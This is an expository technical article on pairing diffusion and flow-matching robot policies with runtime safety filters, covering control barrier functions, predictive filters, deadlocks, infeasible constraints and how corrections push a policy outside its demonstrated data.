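# Combining generative robot policies with formal runtime safety filters

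## How generative policies choose actions and what a safety filter adds

A robot policy is a program that chooses a robot's next action based on its sensor readings. Many current policies for robot arms are generative, meaning they learn a probability distribution over motions from recorded human demonstrations and sample one motion from it at run time, much as an image generator samples an image. They sample using diffusion or flow matching, two closely related techniques.

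A safety filter is separate software between the policy and the motors. It checks every proposed action against a stated constraint, such as that no part of the arm touches the shelf, and then passes the action on, changes it or replaces it. Control engineers can prove, under explicit assumptions, that the filtered robot never violates the constraint. The policy's training doesn't support such a proof. However, the filter contains no model of the task, so a correction that keeps the arm off the shelf may also keep it from reaching the cup it was supposed to fetch.

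### From noise to a chunk of actions

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, took diffusion, by then a standard way to generate images, and applied it to robot actions. During training, a computer takes a short sequence of actions from a demonstration, adds Gaussian noise of random strength, and adjusts a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ until it predicts that noise from the noisy sequence and the current camera images. At run time the policy starts from pure noise $A^K$ and removes a little of it at a time:

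$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Here $O$ is the observation, $k$ counts down from $K$ to 0, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ follow a preset schedule. At $k=0$, the result is a sequence of actions that the robot can execute.

Flow matching, which Lipman and colleagues introduced in 2023 for generative models in general, gets to the same place along a smoother route. Take a demonstrated sequence $a$ and a noise sample $z$, and join them by a straight line, $a_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)z$, with $\tau$ running from 0 to 1. The velocity along that line is $a - z$. A network $v_\theta$ learns to predict this velocity at random points on a great many such lines. To produce an action, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the learned velocities:

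$$\frac{d a_\tau}{d\tau} = v_\theta(a_\tau, \tau, o), \qquad a_0 = z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

In practice, the policy takes a handful of small steps, $a_{\tau+\delta} = a_\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(a_\tau,\tau,o)$, with $\delta = 0.1$ for ten steps. As Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Much Ado About Noising*, the output is a deterministic function of the initial noise $z$ and the observation $o$. All the randomness therefore comes from $z$, and the same scene with the same $z$ gives the same motion.

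The policy generates an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in a single call. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, takes new camera images and calls the policy again. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps worked best on most of their tasks. Executing fewer made consecutive motions inconsistent, while executing more made the robot react too slowly. Their real robot received ten commands a second, which the controller interpolated to 125 a second. Ten denoising steps took about 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

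*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first flow-matching vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that maps camera images and a language instruction to robot actions. It was built by attaching a flow-matching output stage to a vision-language model. One call took 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. The ten flow steps took 27 milliseconds, and processing the images and instruction took most of the rest. Its successor uses five steps (*π0.7*, 2026), while the humanoid model in *Being-M0.7* (2026) uses ten.

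| Policy | Denoising steps | Actions per chunk | Executed before the next call | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (Black and colleagues) | 10 | 50 | 25, or 16 on slower arms | 50, or 20 on slower arms |
| *π0.7* | 5 | 50 | 15 or 25 | 50, or 20 on one arm type |
| *Being-M0.7* | 10 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

The number of steps varies more than the table shows. GR00T N1.5, a model from NVIDIA, uses four steps, according to *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026). *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses one step to generate a chunk of ten actions, and the robot executes five of them.

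Denoising time is different from motion time. Denoising time counts the internal steps that turn noise into an action chunk, while motion time is the physical time in which the robot moves. *Being-M0.7* uses ten denoising steps, and the whole 0.6-second chunk is present at every step, at first as noise and later as something close to a plan. A constraint imposed at the fourth step therefore acts on a half-formed plan for the whole chunk rather than on the robot's movement at that moment.

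Motion time affects safety more directly. Black and colleagues executed each chunk of actions without revising it, so at 50 commands a second the robot ran for half a second on one set of images. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels half a metre in that time. If someone reaches into the workspace just after the cameras capture those images, the policy cannot respond until its next call.

Many of the large models now in use generate actions by flow matching. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has about five billion parameters, 860 million of them in the flow-matching stage. In October 2026 the company opened a service that lets other firms fine-tune and run its latest models remotely (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026); its older π0 and π0.5 are free to download. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and the model in *Rho* (2026) also generate action chunks by flow matching. A newer type, the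 world-action model, predicts the coming scene together with the actions. The six-billion-parameter model in *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) denoises future images, 3D geometry and object features jointly with the motion.

Not every VLA is generative. *When to Switch* (2026) covers both GR00T N1.6 and OpenVLA-OFT, which computes its action chunk by regression and has no denoising loop. A filter on the finished action works with either model, but a method that intervenes during denoising can't be used with OpenVLA-OFT.

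### Left, right and the average of the two

Suppose a cup stands behind a bottle, and half the demonstrators reached around the left of the bottle and half around the right. A regression policy minimises the expected squared error $\mathbb{E}\,\|\pi(o) - a\|^2$, and the minimiser is the conditional mean, $\mathbb{E}[a \mid o]$. If the two routes pass 30 cm to either side of the bottle, their mean passes through it, so the best-fitting policy hits the bottle even though every demonstration was safe.

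A flow policy can escape this because it averages velocities and recomputes the average at every step. At $\tau = 0$, the noise carries no information about the route, and the learned velocity points to the middle. But one step covers only a tenth of the way, so a sample that began slightly to the left is still slightly to the left. Most of the training lines through that point came from left-hand demonstrations, so the next velocity points further left. By $\tau = 1$, the sample has reached one of the routes.

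Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, prove that in the ideal case the space of initial noise splits into zones, one for each distinct way of doing the task (a "mode"), and each zone has exactly the probability of its mode. In real policies, limited data, limited network capacity and a small number of steps blur the borders between zones, and a sample is no longer guaranteed to keep its proper mode once the sampling error is as large as the sample's distance from the border. In the bottle example, the border between left and right is where the bottle stands, so a generative policy makes the bad middle path much less likely but does not rule it out.

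Researchers disagree about how much of this happens in practice. Chi and colleagues presented multimodality, the ability to represent several distinct ways of acting, as a main reason to use diffusion. In Push-T, a benchmark where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, their policy approached the block from the left and right about equally often and stayed with one side within each run. Two rival methods favoured one side, and a third failed to settle on either.

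Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that regression policies performed about as well as flow policies with the same network architectures on nearly all of 28 benchmarks, with clear gaps only on tasks that demand high precision. At the symmetric position in Push-T, all the samples from their flow policy went to the same side. They also had the robot execute the average of 64 samples instead of a single one. This should have greatly reduced success if the samples were split between two routes, but success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang, an insertion task. They credit the advantage of generative policies to computing the action over several steps, each with its own training signal and with noise added during training. A two-step regression policy built on that principle roughly matched flow.

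That is good evidence that multimodality does not explain the benchmark scores. The averaging argument still holds for data that contains two routes, and obstacles tend to produce such data. Pan and colleagues' result also matters for safety, because if a policy should have learned two routes but learned only one, and an obstacle blocks that route, drawing more samples will not produce the other.

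### What imitation leaves open

Training a policy only on collision-free demonstrations does not guarantee that it will avoid collisions. The training loss is an average over recorded data, so a policy can have a very low loss and still be badly wrong in a rare scene. The loss also has no term for the collision constraint, so a path that clears a bottle by a centimetre and one that clips it by a centimetre can fit the same demonstration almost equally well.

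There is also a mathematical obstacle to ruling out collisions. Ma and colleagues show that, under standard smoothness conditions, the ideal flow is a continuous one-to-one map from all of noise space onto all of action space, with a continuous inverse. Because Gaussian noise gives some probability to every open region of noise space, every open region of action space also gets some probability, including those that lead to collisions. That probability may be tiny, but more demonstrations of the same kind would not make it zero.

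The more ordinary problem is that the constraint often did not exist when the policy was trained. Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, give the example of a wine glass left next to a drawer that a robot has to open. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, add that such policies are particularly error-prone in situations unlike their training data, which is where a safety property matters most. Prompting does not solve the problem either. *π0.7* is trained partly on failed episodes with the mistakes labelled, and its run-time prompt specifies top quality and no mistakes. This makes clean motions more likely but places no bound on any single sampled motion.

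Bhattacharya and colleagues tested generative policies without any safety protection. In simulation, a seven-joint arm had to move a small cube from a shelf to a table around obstacles that were absent from the demonstrations. Over 150 tasks, the unmodified flow policy reached its goal in 75.3% of runs and collided in 80.0%. It completed the task without a collision in 3.3%. On a real arm, π0.5 had to put an apple on a plate with other objects near the apple, and it did so without a collision in two of 20 trials (10%).

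These numbers show why one metric is not enough. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task, even if it hits something on the way. The safety score is the share of trials without a violation. The safe success rate is the share in which the robot completes the task without violating the constraint. The shelf policy has a respectable success rate despite its collisions, and a robot that is switched off would have a perfect safety score. The safe success rate also cannot be calculated from the other two. Of the 150 shelf runs, 30 were collision-free, and the robot failed to complete the task in 25 of those.

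None of these scores is a formal guarantee, which is a theorem that the constraint holds under stated assumptions. A robot that completes 150 trials without a collision could still have a true collision rate of about 2%, at the 95% confidence level.

### A monitor, a rule for intervening and a fallback

Most recent work uses the definition of a safety filter from a 2024 review by Hsu and colleagues. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) restates that definition in terms of three components. Below, $x$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and $u$ is the nominal action, which the policy proposes.

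The fallback $\pi_s(x)$ is a simple controller that keeps the robot safe without attempting the task, for example by braking. The monitor $\Delta(x,u)$ is a score that turns negative if taking the action $u$ would leave the robot in a state from which the fallback could no longer protect it. The intervention rule $\phi$ combines them, in the plainest case by switching:

$$\phi(x,u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } \Delta(x,u) \ge 0 \\ \pi_s(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

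Projection, one of the gentler rules, replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. It often uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may use up its safety margin. The basic driving filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) blends the policy's command with braking once the stopping margin gets small. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) argues that researchers have put much less thought into the intervention rule than into monitors and fallbacks, and that most filters still make an all-or-nothing choice.

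The monitor has to look ahead because checking only the present state for collisions detects them too late to prevent them. An action that violates no constraint now can still lead to a state in which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

Consider a robot driving straight at a wall at 1 m/s, with brakes that slow it by at most 2 m/s². To stop, it needs

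$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.25 \text{ m}$$

At 0.2 m from the wall, the robot is touching nothing, so a collision checker would report no collision. But even with the brakes fully on, the robot will hit the wall about 0.28 seconds later at roughly 0.45 m/s.

The safe states are therefore those with enough room left to stop, $d \ge v^2/2b$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall. The difference $h = d - v^2/2b$ is the stopping margin. Under full braking, $d$ and $v^2/2b$ both fall at rate $v$, so $h$ stays constant until the robot stops. This makes the set of states with $h \ge 0$ a control-invariant safe set, which means that from every state in it, some allowed control keeps the robot inside, and so free of violations, for all future time. The set of collision-free states, $d > 0$, is not control-invariant because it includes states where the robot is moving too fast to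 stop before the wall.

Suppose the policy sends this robot the command "keep going at 1 m/s" every 0.02 seconds. At 0.28 m from the wall, one more such command would bring the robot to 0.26 m, where it could still stop, so the filter passes the command. At 0.26 m, the same command would bring it to 0.24 m, too close to stop in time. The filter brakes instead, and the robot comes to rest 1 cm from the wall.

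In the same example, a filter that checks every 0.02-second command can let the robot run at full speed until it is about 0.27 m away. A filter that could intervene only between action chunks, every half second, would have to start braking at up to 0.75 m.

The fallback determines how restrictive the filter is. With brakes half as strong, the stopping distance doubles to 0.5 m, and the filter overrides many actions that would be safe with the stronger brakes. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three families of filters by the set of states in which each leaves the policy's action unchanged.

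### Why the proof does not involve the policy

The classical guarantee follows by induction over time steps. Suppose the robot is inside the control-invariant set. If the proposed action passes the monitor, the next state is also in the set, because that is what the monitor tests. If the action fails, the robot executes the fallback, which keeps it in the set by construction. The robot therefore stays in the set at every step, provided it starts there.

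The proof uses the robot's dynamics, the state, the monitor and the fallback. The policy only proposes actions, so the proof holds whether they come from a flow model, a regression network or a random number generator. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) described its filter as suitable for arbitrary control policies. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends the result to more complicated specifications, such as reaching one place before another, through what it calls the universal safety filter theorem.

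The filter's guarantee doesn't depend on the internals of the policy network, which is a large practical advantage. Nobody knows how to verify a network with five billion parameters directly, and a customer who uses one through a remote service may never see its weights. The supplier can also replace the model without changing anything on the robot. Each update would void a guarantee that depended on the network's internals, but the filter's guarantee still holds as long as the robot, its sensors and its surroundings meet the assumptions.

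Those assumptions are demanding. *Physical AI* (2026) lists recent state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the robot can perform, and a fallback for when the filter's optimisation fails. The guarantee also doesn't cover task completion, so a robot that brakes in front of the wall and stays there forever still satisfies the theorem. Each intervention also changes which states the policy encounters next, so a filter can push the policy into situations that its demonstrations never covered.

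A constraint can act at four places between the noise and the motors:

- on the finished action, which the filter changes as little as possible just before the robot executes it;
- on the planned path, which the filter checks as a whole while it keeps a failsafe trajectory, usually a verified stop, ready;
- inside the sampling process, where a correction at each denoising step steers the chunk as it forms;
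- through repeated sampling, where the policy draws again until a chunk satisfies the constraint.

Correcting an action or checking a path requires only the policy's output, so both work with a model that runs on someone else's servers. Steering the sampler requires access to its intermediate steps. Redrawing requires time for further calls, and a chunk that passes its check can still leave the robot in the same position as the one 0.2 m from the wall. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that their own sampler cannot recover if a chunk is safe in itself but has no safe continuation.

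## Correcting each action by the smallest safe change

Filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one often take their constraint from a control barrier function (CBF).

### From a safe set to a limit on each action

The engineer starts by choosing a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. The safe set is $\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$. The robot moves according to

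$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$$

where $f$ describes what the robot would do with no command, and $g$ describes how the command $u$ changes that. By the chain rule, $h$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{h} = \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big)$$

The obvious rule would be never to let $h$ fall. That would be safe, but it would also stop an arm a metre from a shelf from moving any closer. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, used a weaker condition:

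$$\dot{h} + \alpha(h) \ge 0$$

Here $\alpha$ is a continuous, strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, so $h$ is allowed to fall quickly far from the boundary but not at all at the boundary. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) notes that most designers use a linear function, $\alpha(h) = \alpha h$, where the constant $\alpha$ has units of inverse seconds.

The linear condition keeps the robot in the safe set by limiting how fast $h$ can fall. In the worst case it allows, $\dot h = -\alpha h$, the solution is $h(t) = h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Any motion that satisfies the condition keeps $h$ on or above that curve, so a robot that starts inside the set stays inside, which makes the set forward invariant.

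For a general $\alpha$, Ames and colleagues use Nagumo's theorem, under which a set is forward invariant if $h$ never decreases on its boundary. At $h = 0$ the term $\alpha(h)$ vanishes, so the condition becomes $\dot h \ge 0$. Their proof also requires the command to vary continuously with the state. A policy that draws fresh noise at every call violates this requirement because its commands jump. With a linear $\alpha$, the safety guarantee still holds because the exponential bound applies between jumps and carries over from each interval to the next.

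Ames and colleagues show that if the set is closed, bounded and forward invariant, then $h$ satisfies the inequality for some choice of $\alpha$, so the condition is no stricter than necessary. If a disturbance pushes the robot slightly outside the set, $\alpha(h)$ becomes negative and the inequality requires $h$ to increase, which brings the robot back towards the set.

### Finding the closest allowed action

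The inequality is linear in $u$, so it divides all possible commands into an allowed half and a forbidden half with a flat boundary between them. The filter chooses the allowed command closest to the nominal action $u_{\text{nom}}$:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h^\top (f + gu) + \alpha(h) \ge 0$$

This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. With a single constraint, it has an explicit solution, which Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, write in terms of a margin $\eta = \nabla h^\top(f + g u_{\text{nom}}) + \alpha(h)$. If $\eta \ge 0$, the nominal action passes unchanged. Otherwise,

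$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} - \eta\,\frac{g^\top \nabla h}{\|g^\top \nabla h\|^2}$$

The correction moves the command straight towards the allowed half and stops at its edge.

Such programs take little computation to solve. Ames and colleagues mention walking robots and scale-model cars that solve similar ones 200 to 1,000 times a second, far more often than a robot can call a policy such as π0. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) place the program between a VLA and a real robot arm. Their $h$ measures the gap between an ellipsoid around the robot and one around an obstacle that the system locates in camera images.

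### A gripper five centimetres from a shelf

Suppose a gripper is moving towards the flat front of a shelf. The policy commands velocities, which the arm follows exactly, so $f = 0$ and $g$ is the identity. Let $h$ be the spare clearance, the distance to the shelf beyond a fixed margin, and suppose that $h = 0.05$ m and $\alpha = 2$ per second. Moving forward at speed $v$ reduces $h$ at the rate $v$, so the condition becomes

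$$-v + 2 \times 0.05 \ge 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad v \le 0.1 \text{ m/s}$$

The policy proposes 0.3 m/s forward and 0.1 m/s sideways. The margin is $\eta = -0.3 + 0.1 = -0.2$, and $\nabla h = (-1, 0)$ because only forward motion uses up clearance. The formula gives

$$u^* = (0.3,\ 0.1) - (0.2,\ 0) = (0.1,\ 0.1)$$

The filter cuts the forward speed to the limit and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The limit falls as the gripper advances and the clearance shrinks. If the policy keeps outputting 0.3 m/s, about 18 mm of clearance remains after half a second, 7 mm after one second and 1 mm after two.

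The filter has to make this correction for every action, as Huang and colleagues do, not just once per chunk. A chunk of eight actions at 30 per second lasts 0.27 seconds. At 0.3 m/s the gripper covers 0.08 m in that time, which is more than the 0.05 m available. Correcting only the first action barely helps, because the remaining seven still carry the gripper 0.07 m.

Even a filter that checks every action holds each command for a short time. If it allows the full speed $\alpha h$ and holds it for $T$ seconds, the clearance falls from $h$ to $h(1 - \alpha T)$, which stays non-negative only if $\alpha T \le 1$. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore sets how often the filter must run, as well as how early and how hard it brakes. For an approach at 0.3 m/s, the numbers are:

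| α (per second) | Clearance at which slowing begins | Initial deceleration | Longest safe time between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 m | 0.6 m/s² | 0.5 s |
| 10 | 0.03 m | 3 m/s² | 0.1 s |
| 30 | 0.01 m | 9 m/s² | 0.033 s |

A small $\alpha$ gives gentle braking but interferes with motions that would have been safe anyway. If $\alpha$ is large, the filter intervenes late, which requires strong motors and frequent checks. These figures are for a flat, stationary shelf and an arm that tracks its commands perfectly.

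### What happens to the policy's samples

Suppose that, for the gripper near the shelf, a generative policy samples forward speeds evenly between 0 and 0.4 m/s. The filter leaves the quarter of samples below 0.1 m/s unchanged and lowers the rest to exactly 0.1 m/s.

Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* that whenever the filter intervenes, it makes $\dot h$ exactly equal to $-\alpha h$. Every corrected action therefore lies on the constraint boundary and approaches the obstacle as fast as the condition permits. The corrected actions concentrate at this limit instead of keeping the spread that the policy learned from its demonstrators.

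The correction also changes the direction of motion. The proposed action, 0.3 m/s forward and 0.1 m/s sideways, is 18 degrees off straight ahead, and the correction increases that to 45 degrees. If the proposed action was part of a curve around the edge of the shelf, the gripper is now on a different curve. Huang and colleagues describe this as a gap between the demonstrated and the filtered action distributions.

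A different problem arises when the policy has learned two routes. In the earlier example of the cup behind the bottle, suppose the demonstrations pass on both sides, but someone has since put a box across the left-hand route. If the policy samples a left-hand motion, the filter receives only that sample, and the closest allowed action is a slower motion to the left. The quadratic program does not represent the right-hand route, even though the policy could have sampled it.

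Listing the right-hand route as an option would not help either, as long as the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one. Suppose the left-hand proposal is 0.3 m/s forward and 0.1 m/s to the left, and the limit is 0.1 m/s forward. Slowing down changes the command by 0.2 m/s, while switching to 0.1 m/s forward and 0.2 m/s to the right changes it by 0.36 m/s. The filter therefore slows the robot down, because it compares only velocities and doesn't consider which action gets the robot to the cup.

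The policy's next call starts from fresh noise, so it could draw the other side. But by then the gripper is already on the left, and a policy that has learned to commit to a side will probably draw left again. Drawing several samples before acting would address this directly. Methods that impose the barrier condition in denoising time might also address it, if they act before the sample has settled on a side.

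### Slowed to a standstill

If a round post stands between the gripper and its goal, and the policy proposes moving straight at the goal, the proposal has no sideways component for the filter to preserve. The filter reduces the approach speed to $\alpha h$, so the gripper slows down as the clearance shrinks and never passes the post. This is a deadlock, even though the constraint holds throughout.

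Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, derive exactly when it occurs. They assume a nominal controller that would bring the robot to its goal from anywhere if there were no filter. Write $\tilde f(x)$ for the robot's velocity under that controller. The filtered robot can come to rest at a point $x_*$ other than the goal if and only if $h(x_*) = 0$ and, for some $\delta < 0$,

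$$\tilde f(x_*) = \delta\, g(x_*)\,g(x_*)^\top \nabla h(x_*)$$

For an arm that follows velocity commands, this means any point on the obstacle's boundary where the proposal points straight into the obstacle. Control theorists call such a point an undesired equilibrium. Mestres and colleagues show that its location doesn't depend on $\alpha$ or on which valid $h$ the designer chooses for a given safe set, so retuning $\alpha$ cannot remove it.

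How much this matters depends on whether the equilibrium is stable. At an unstable equilibrium, a small sideways push grows and the robot slides around the post, but robots from a whole region around a stable equilibrium converge to it. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) showed that filters of this kind can create stable equilibria.

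For motion in a plane around a single bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues prove that if each undesired equilibrium is either stable or a saddle (a point that attracts along some directions and repels along others), there is always one more saddle than there are stable points. The total is therefore odd, and at least one undesired equilibrium is unavoidable. Some starting points lead around the left of the obstacle and others around the right, and for topological reasons a continuous controller must have a dividing line between them, on which the robot goes neither way. Mestres and colleagues also construct a non-convex obstacle that traps the robot at a stable point under every nominal controller that would otherwise reach the goal.

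Chen and colleagues tried to eliminate the stable undesired equilibria by training. They simulated a point moving in a plane and jointly adjusted the nominal controller, the constant $\alpha$ and the weights that define which action counts as "closest". With one round obstacle, the initial controller had a stable undesired equilibrium, and after training every simulated trajectory reached the goal. With five elliptical obstacles and a bounded workspace, the initial controller had three stable undesired equilibria and one unstable one. The undesired equilibria that remained after training were all unstable.

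The weights are part of the filter, not the policy. If they penalise changes unequally in different directions, the filter can add a sideways component to a proposed action that heads straight at an obstacle. Around a bounded obstacle in the plane, however, this can move the last undesired equilibrium to another part of the boundary but cannot remove it.

The randomness of a generative policy should help a little here. Successive samples differ slightly, which would probably nudge the gripper off an unstable equilibrium but would not reliably free it from a stable one. If all the samples head for the same blocked route, the randomness would have essentially no benefit.

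### Robots that stay safe but never settle

Besides getting stuck in place, a filtered robot can fail by repeating the same path forever, which is called a limit cycle. Mestres and colleagues give a three-dimensional example with a ball-shaped obstacle, in which the unfiltered robot spirals in to its goal but the filtered robot can circle endlessly on the ball's surface, whatever $\alpha$ the designer picks. But they prove that in the plane, a large enough $\alpha$ rules out limit cycles.

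Several papers from 2026 work out these effects for linear systems. When the filter is active, it fixes how $h$ changes, and the rest of the state evolves on its own. The robot can recover if that remaining motion dies out, but if it grows, some other part of the state increases without bound even though the filter maintains the constraint.

Kiss and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose sideslip, the angle between where it points and where it travels, must not exceed 2 degrees in one direction. The unfiltered car is stable at every speed, and the filter can only add steering. Below 12.9 m/s, the filtered car always returns to straight driving. Above that speed, the filter creates a saddle point on the constraint boundary. At 30 m/s, a car that starts with zero sideslip recovers only if its initial yaw rate, the speed at which it turns about its vertical axis, is between −5 and 29 degrees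 per second. Outside that range, the filter still keeps the sideslip below 2 degrees, but only by steering harder and harder while the yaw rate grows without limit.

Kiss and colleagues completely characterised the region of recovery for systems with two state variables. With three, they found a system that settles into a permanent oscillation even though it is stable both with the filter active and with it inactive. In another example, where the unfiltered system was unstable, the filter produced chaotic motion that never crossed the constraint.

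*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) covers systems with any number of state variables. It gives a test, based on the eigenvalues of the system with the filter active, that identifies some cases in which trajectories will grow without bound. If the system has a single control input, the result depends on neither the nominal controller nor the filter's settings, so an engineer whose system fails the test would have to change the constraint or the machine.

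All three 2026 papers study linear systems with linear nominal controllers, and the two stability analyses allow only one flat constraint. A robot arm is nonlinear, and a flow policy is very different from a linear controller. The results therefore show that a correct filter can ruin a working controller even in very simple systems, but not how often this happens to an arm driven by a VLA.

### When no allowed action exists

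The discussion so far has assumed that the filter always has an allowed action to choose from, and the guarantee depends on this. A function $h$ is a valid CBF only if, at every state in the safe set, some available command satisfies the inequality. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) notes that any smooth $h$ qualifies if the actuators are unlimited and commands act on $h$ directly. Real motors and brakes have limits, which makes finding a valid $h$ the hard part of the design.

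Ames and colleagues ran into this problem with adaptive cruise control, where a car must stay at least 1.8 seconds times its own speed behind the car in front. In simulation, their first controller kept this distance but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They then built the available braking into the barrier function. Their lane-keeping barrier similarly takes the distance to the edge of the lane and subtracts the distance needed to stop the car's sideways drift.

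For the robot driving at a wall, the equivalent is the stopping margin from before, $h = d - v^2/2b$, with $b$ the strongest braking. If the command is an acceleration $a$, the barrier condition works out as

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $v = 1$ m/s, $b = 2$ m/s² and $\alpha = 2$ per second, the filter stops the robot from speeding up at 0.75 m from the wall. If the robot is still moving at 1 m/s, the filter requires half the available braking at 0.5 m and all of it at 0.25 m. It never commands more braking than the brakes can deliver.

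The plain distance, $h = d$, would not work here. Its rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain the acceleration command, so no choice of command can affect the inequality at that instant. This is common in robotics, because motors produce forces, forces change velocities, and velocities change positions. In their paper on linear systems, Mestres and colleagues restate the standard remedy, the high-order CBF. It defines a second function, $h_1 = \dot h + \alpha_1 h$, and imposes the barrier condition on $h_1$ instead, repeating the step until the command appears. For the wall this gives

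$$h_1 = \alpha_1 d - v, \qquad a \le \alpha_1\alpha_2 d - (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)v$$

The guarantee now covers only states in which both $h$ and $h_1$ are non-negative, and it again assumes unlimited actuators. At the edge of the permitted states, where $v = \alpha_1 d$, the formula requires braking of at least $\alpha_1 v$. With $\alpha_1 = 2$ and brakes limited to 2 m/s², this is possible only up to 1 m/s. Ames and colleagues called the design of CBFs for systems with both indirect action and limited actuators an open question. The stopping margin solves this problem with a simple formula from physics, but an arm with seven joints moving through clutter has no such formula.

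Constraints can also conflict. Suppose the gripper is 0.05 m from the shelf in front of it and 0.05 m from a person's hand, which is approaching from behind at 0.3 m/s. With $\alpha = 2$, the shelf constraint limits the forward speed to 0.1 m/s, while the hand constraint requires at least 0.2 m/s. No command satisfies both, so the quadratic program has no solution.

Designers can add a slack variable that lets the program break a constraint at a price, but the guarantee for that constraint is then gone. Ames and colleagues give slack only to the performance goal, such as reaching the desired cruising speed, and keep safety strict. Chen and colleagues instead merge all their obstacles into a single smooth function,

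$$\tilde h = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-\beta h_j}$$

which is never larger than the smallest $h_j$ and falls short of it by at most $(\log M)/\beta$. This makes the filter fast, since one constraint has an explicit solution. It does not create an escape where there is none. Halfway between the shelf and the hand the two gradients cancel, and no command changes $\tilde h$ at all.

### Planning a way out before acting

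A predictive safety filter does without a formula for $h$. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed one for reinforcement learning, building on model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead and executes only the beginning. In its basic form, without a term for model uncertainty, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2$$

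subject to a model of the robot, the safety constraints at every step, the actuator limits, and a requirement that the final state lie in a terminal set where the robot can remain safe indefinitely. Among stationary surroundings, the simplest terminal set consists of the collision-free states in which the robot is at rest, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026). The robot executes $u_0$. The other planned actions are a backup, which it follows only if it has to.

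The guarantee again works by induction. If a valid plan exists now, the rest of that plan is still valid after the first action, and the robot can extend it by staying in the terminal set. A valid plan therefore exists at the next step too, a property called recursive feasibility. If the solver runs out of time, the robot can keep following the previous plan.

A predictive filter needs no special treatment for actuator limits or indirect dynamics, because its model already includes them. At 0.26 m from the wall, the switching filter had to brake the robot fully. The predictive filter calculates that braking at about half strength for one 0.02-second step still leaves room to stop, so it brakes only that much.

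The filter must solve a larger optimisation problem at every step, over a whole sequence of actions and usually with non-linear dynamics. The horizon also has to be long enough for the robot to reach the terminal set. With a horizon of 0.2 seconds and a maximum braking deceleration of 2 m/s², only a robot moving at 0.4 m/s or less can stop in time. The filter would then have to limit the robot to about that speed everywhere, even in an empty room.

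Model errors can also make the filter fail, because a robot that ends up slightly off its predicted state may have no valid plan from there. To address this, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, propose a second optimisation with softened constraints. It always has a solution and steers the robot back to states from which the original problem is solvable, but the robot may violate constraints while it recovers.

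A filter that looks ahead can still deadlock the robot, because its objective measures only the change to the next action. If the policy keeps proposing to drive straight at the post, the filter lets the gripper advance until it has just enough room to stop, then holds it there, even when the path on either side is clear.

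## How a corrected action degrades the actions that follow

A filter can also make a task fail while the robot keeps moving. Each correction takes the robot somewhere slightly different from where the policy was heading, and the policy has to choose its next action from there. If no demonstrator ever passed through that position, the next proposed action is likely to be worse, and therefore more likely to need correcting. The new correction can take the robot even further from the training data. The robot may satisfy the safety constraint at every step and still fail to grasp the object.

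### Out of the demonstrated corridor

Suppose all the demonstrators moved the gripper to a sponge, staying within a few centimetres of a straight line. Their recordings cover a narrow corridor of positions, and the training loss measures the policy's errors only inside it. Now someone puts a bottle in the corridor, and the filter deflects the gripper 10 cm to the left. From there the wrist camera captures the sponge at an angle that appears in none of the recordings, and training barely constrained the network's output for such an image.

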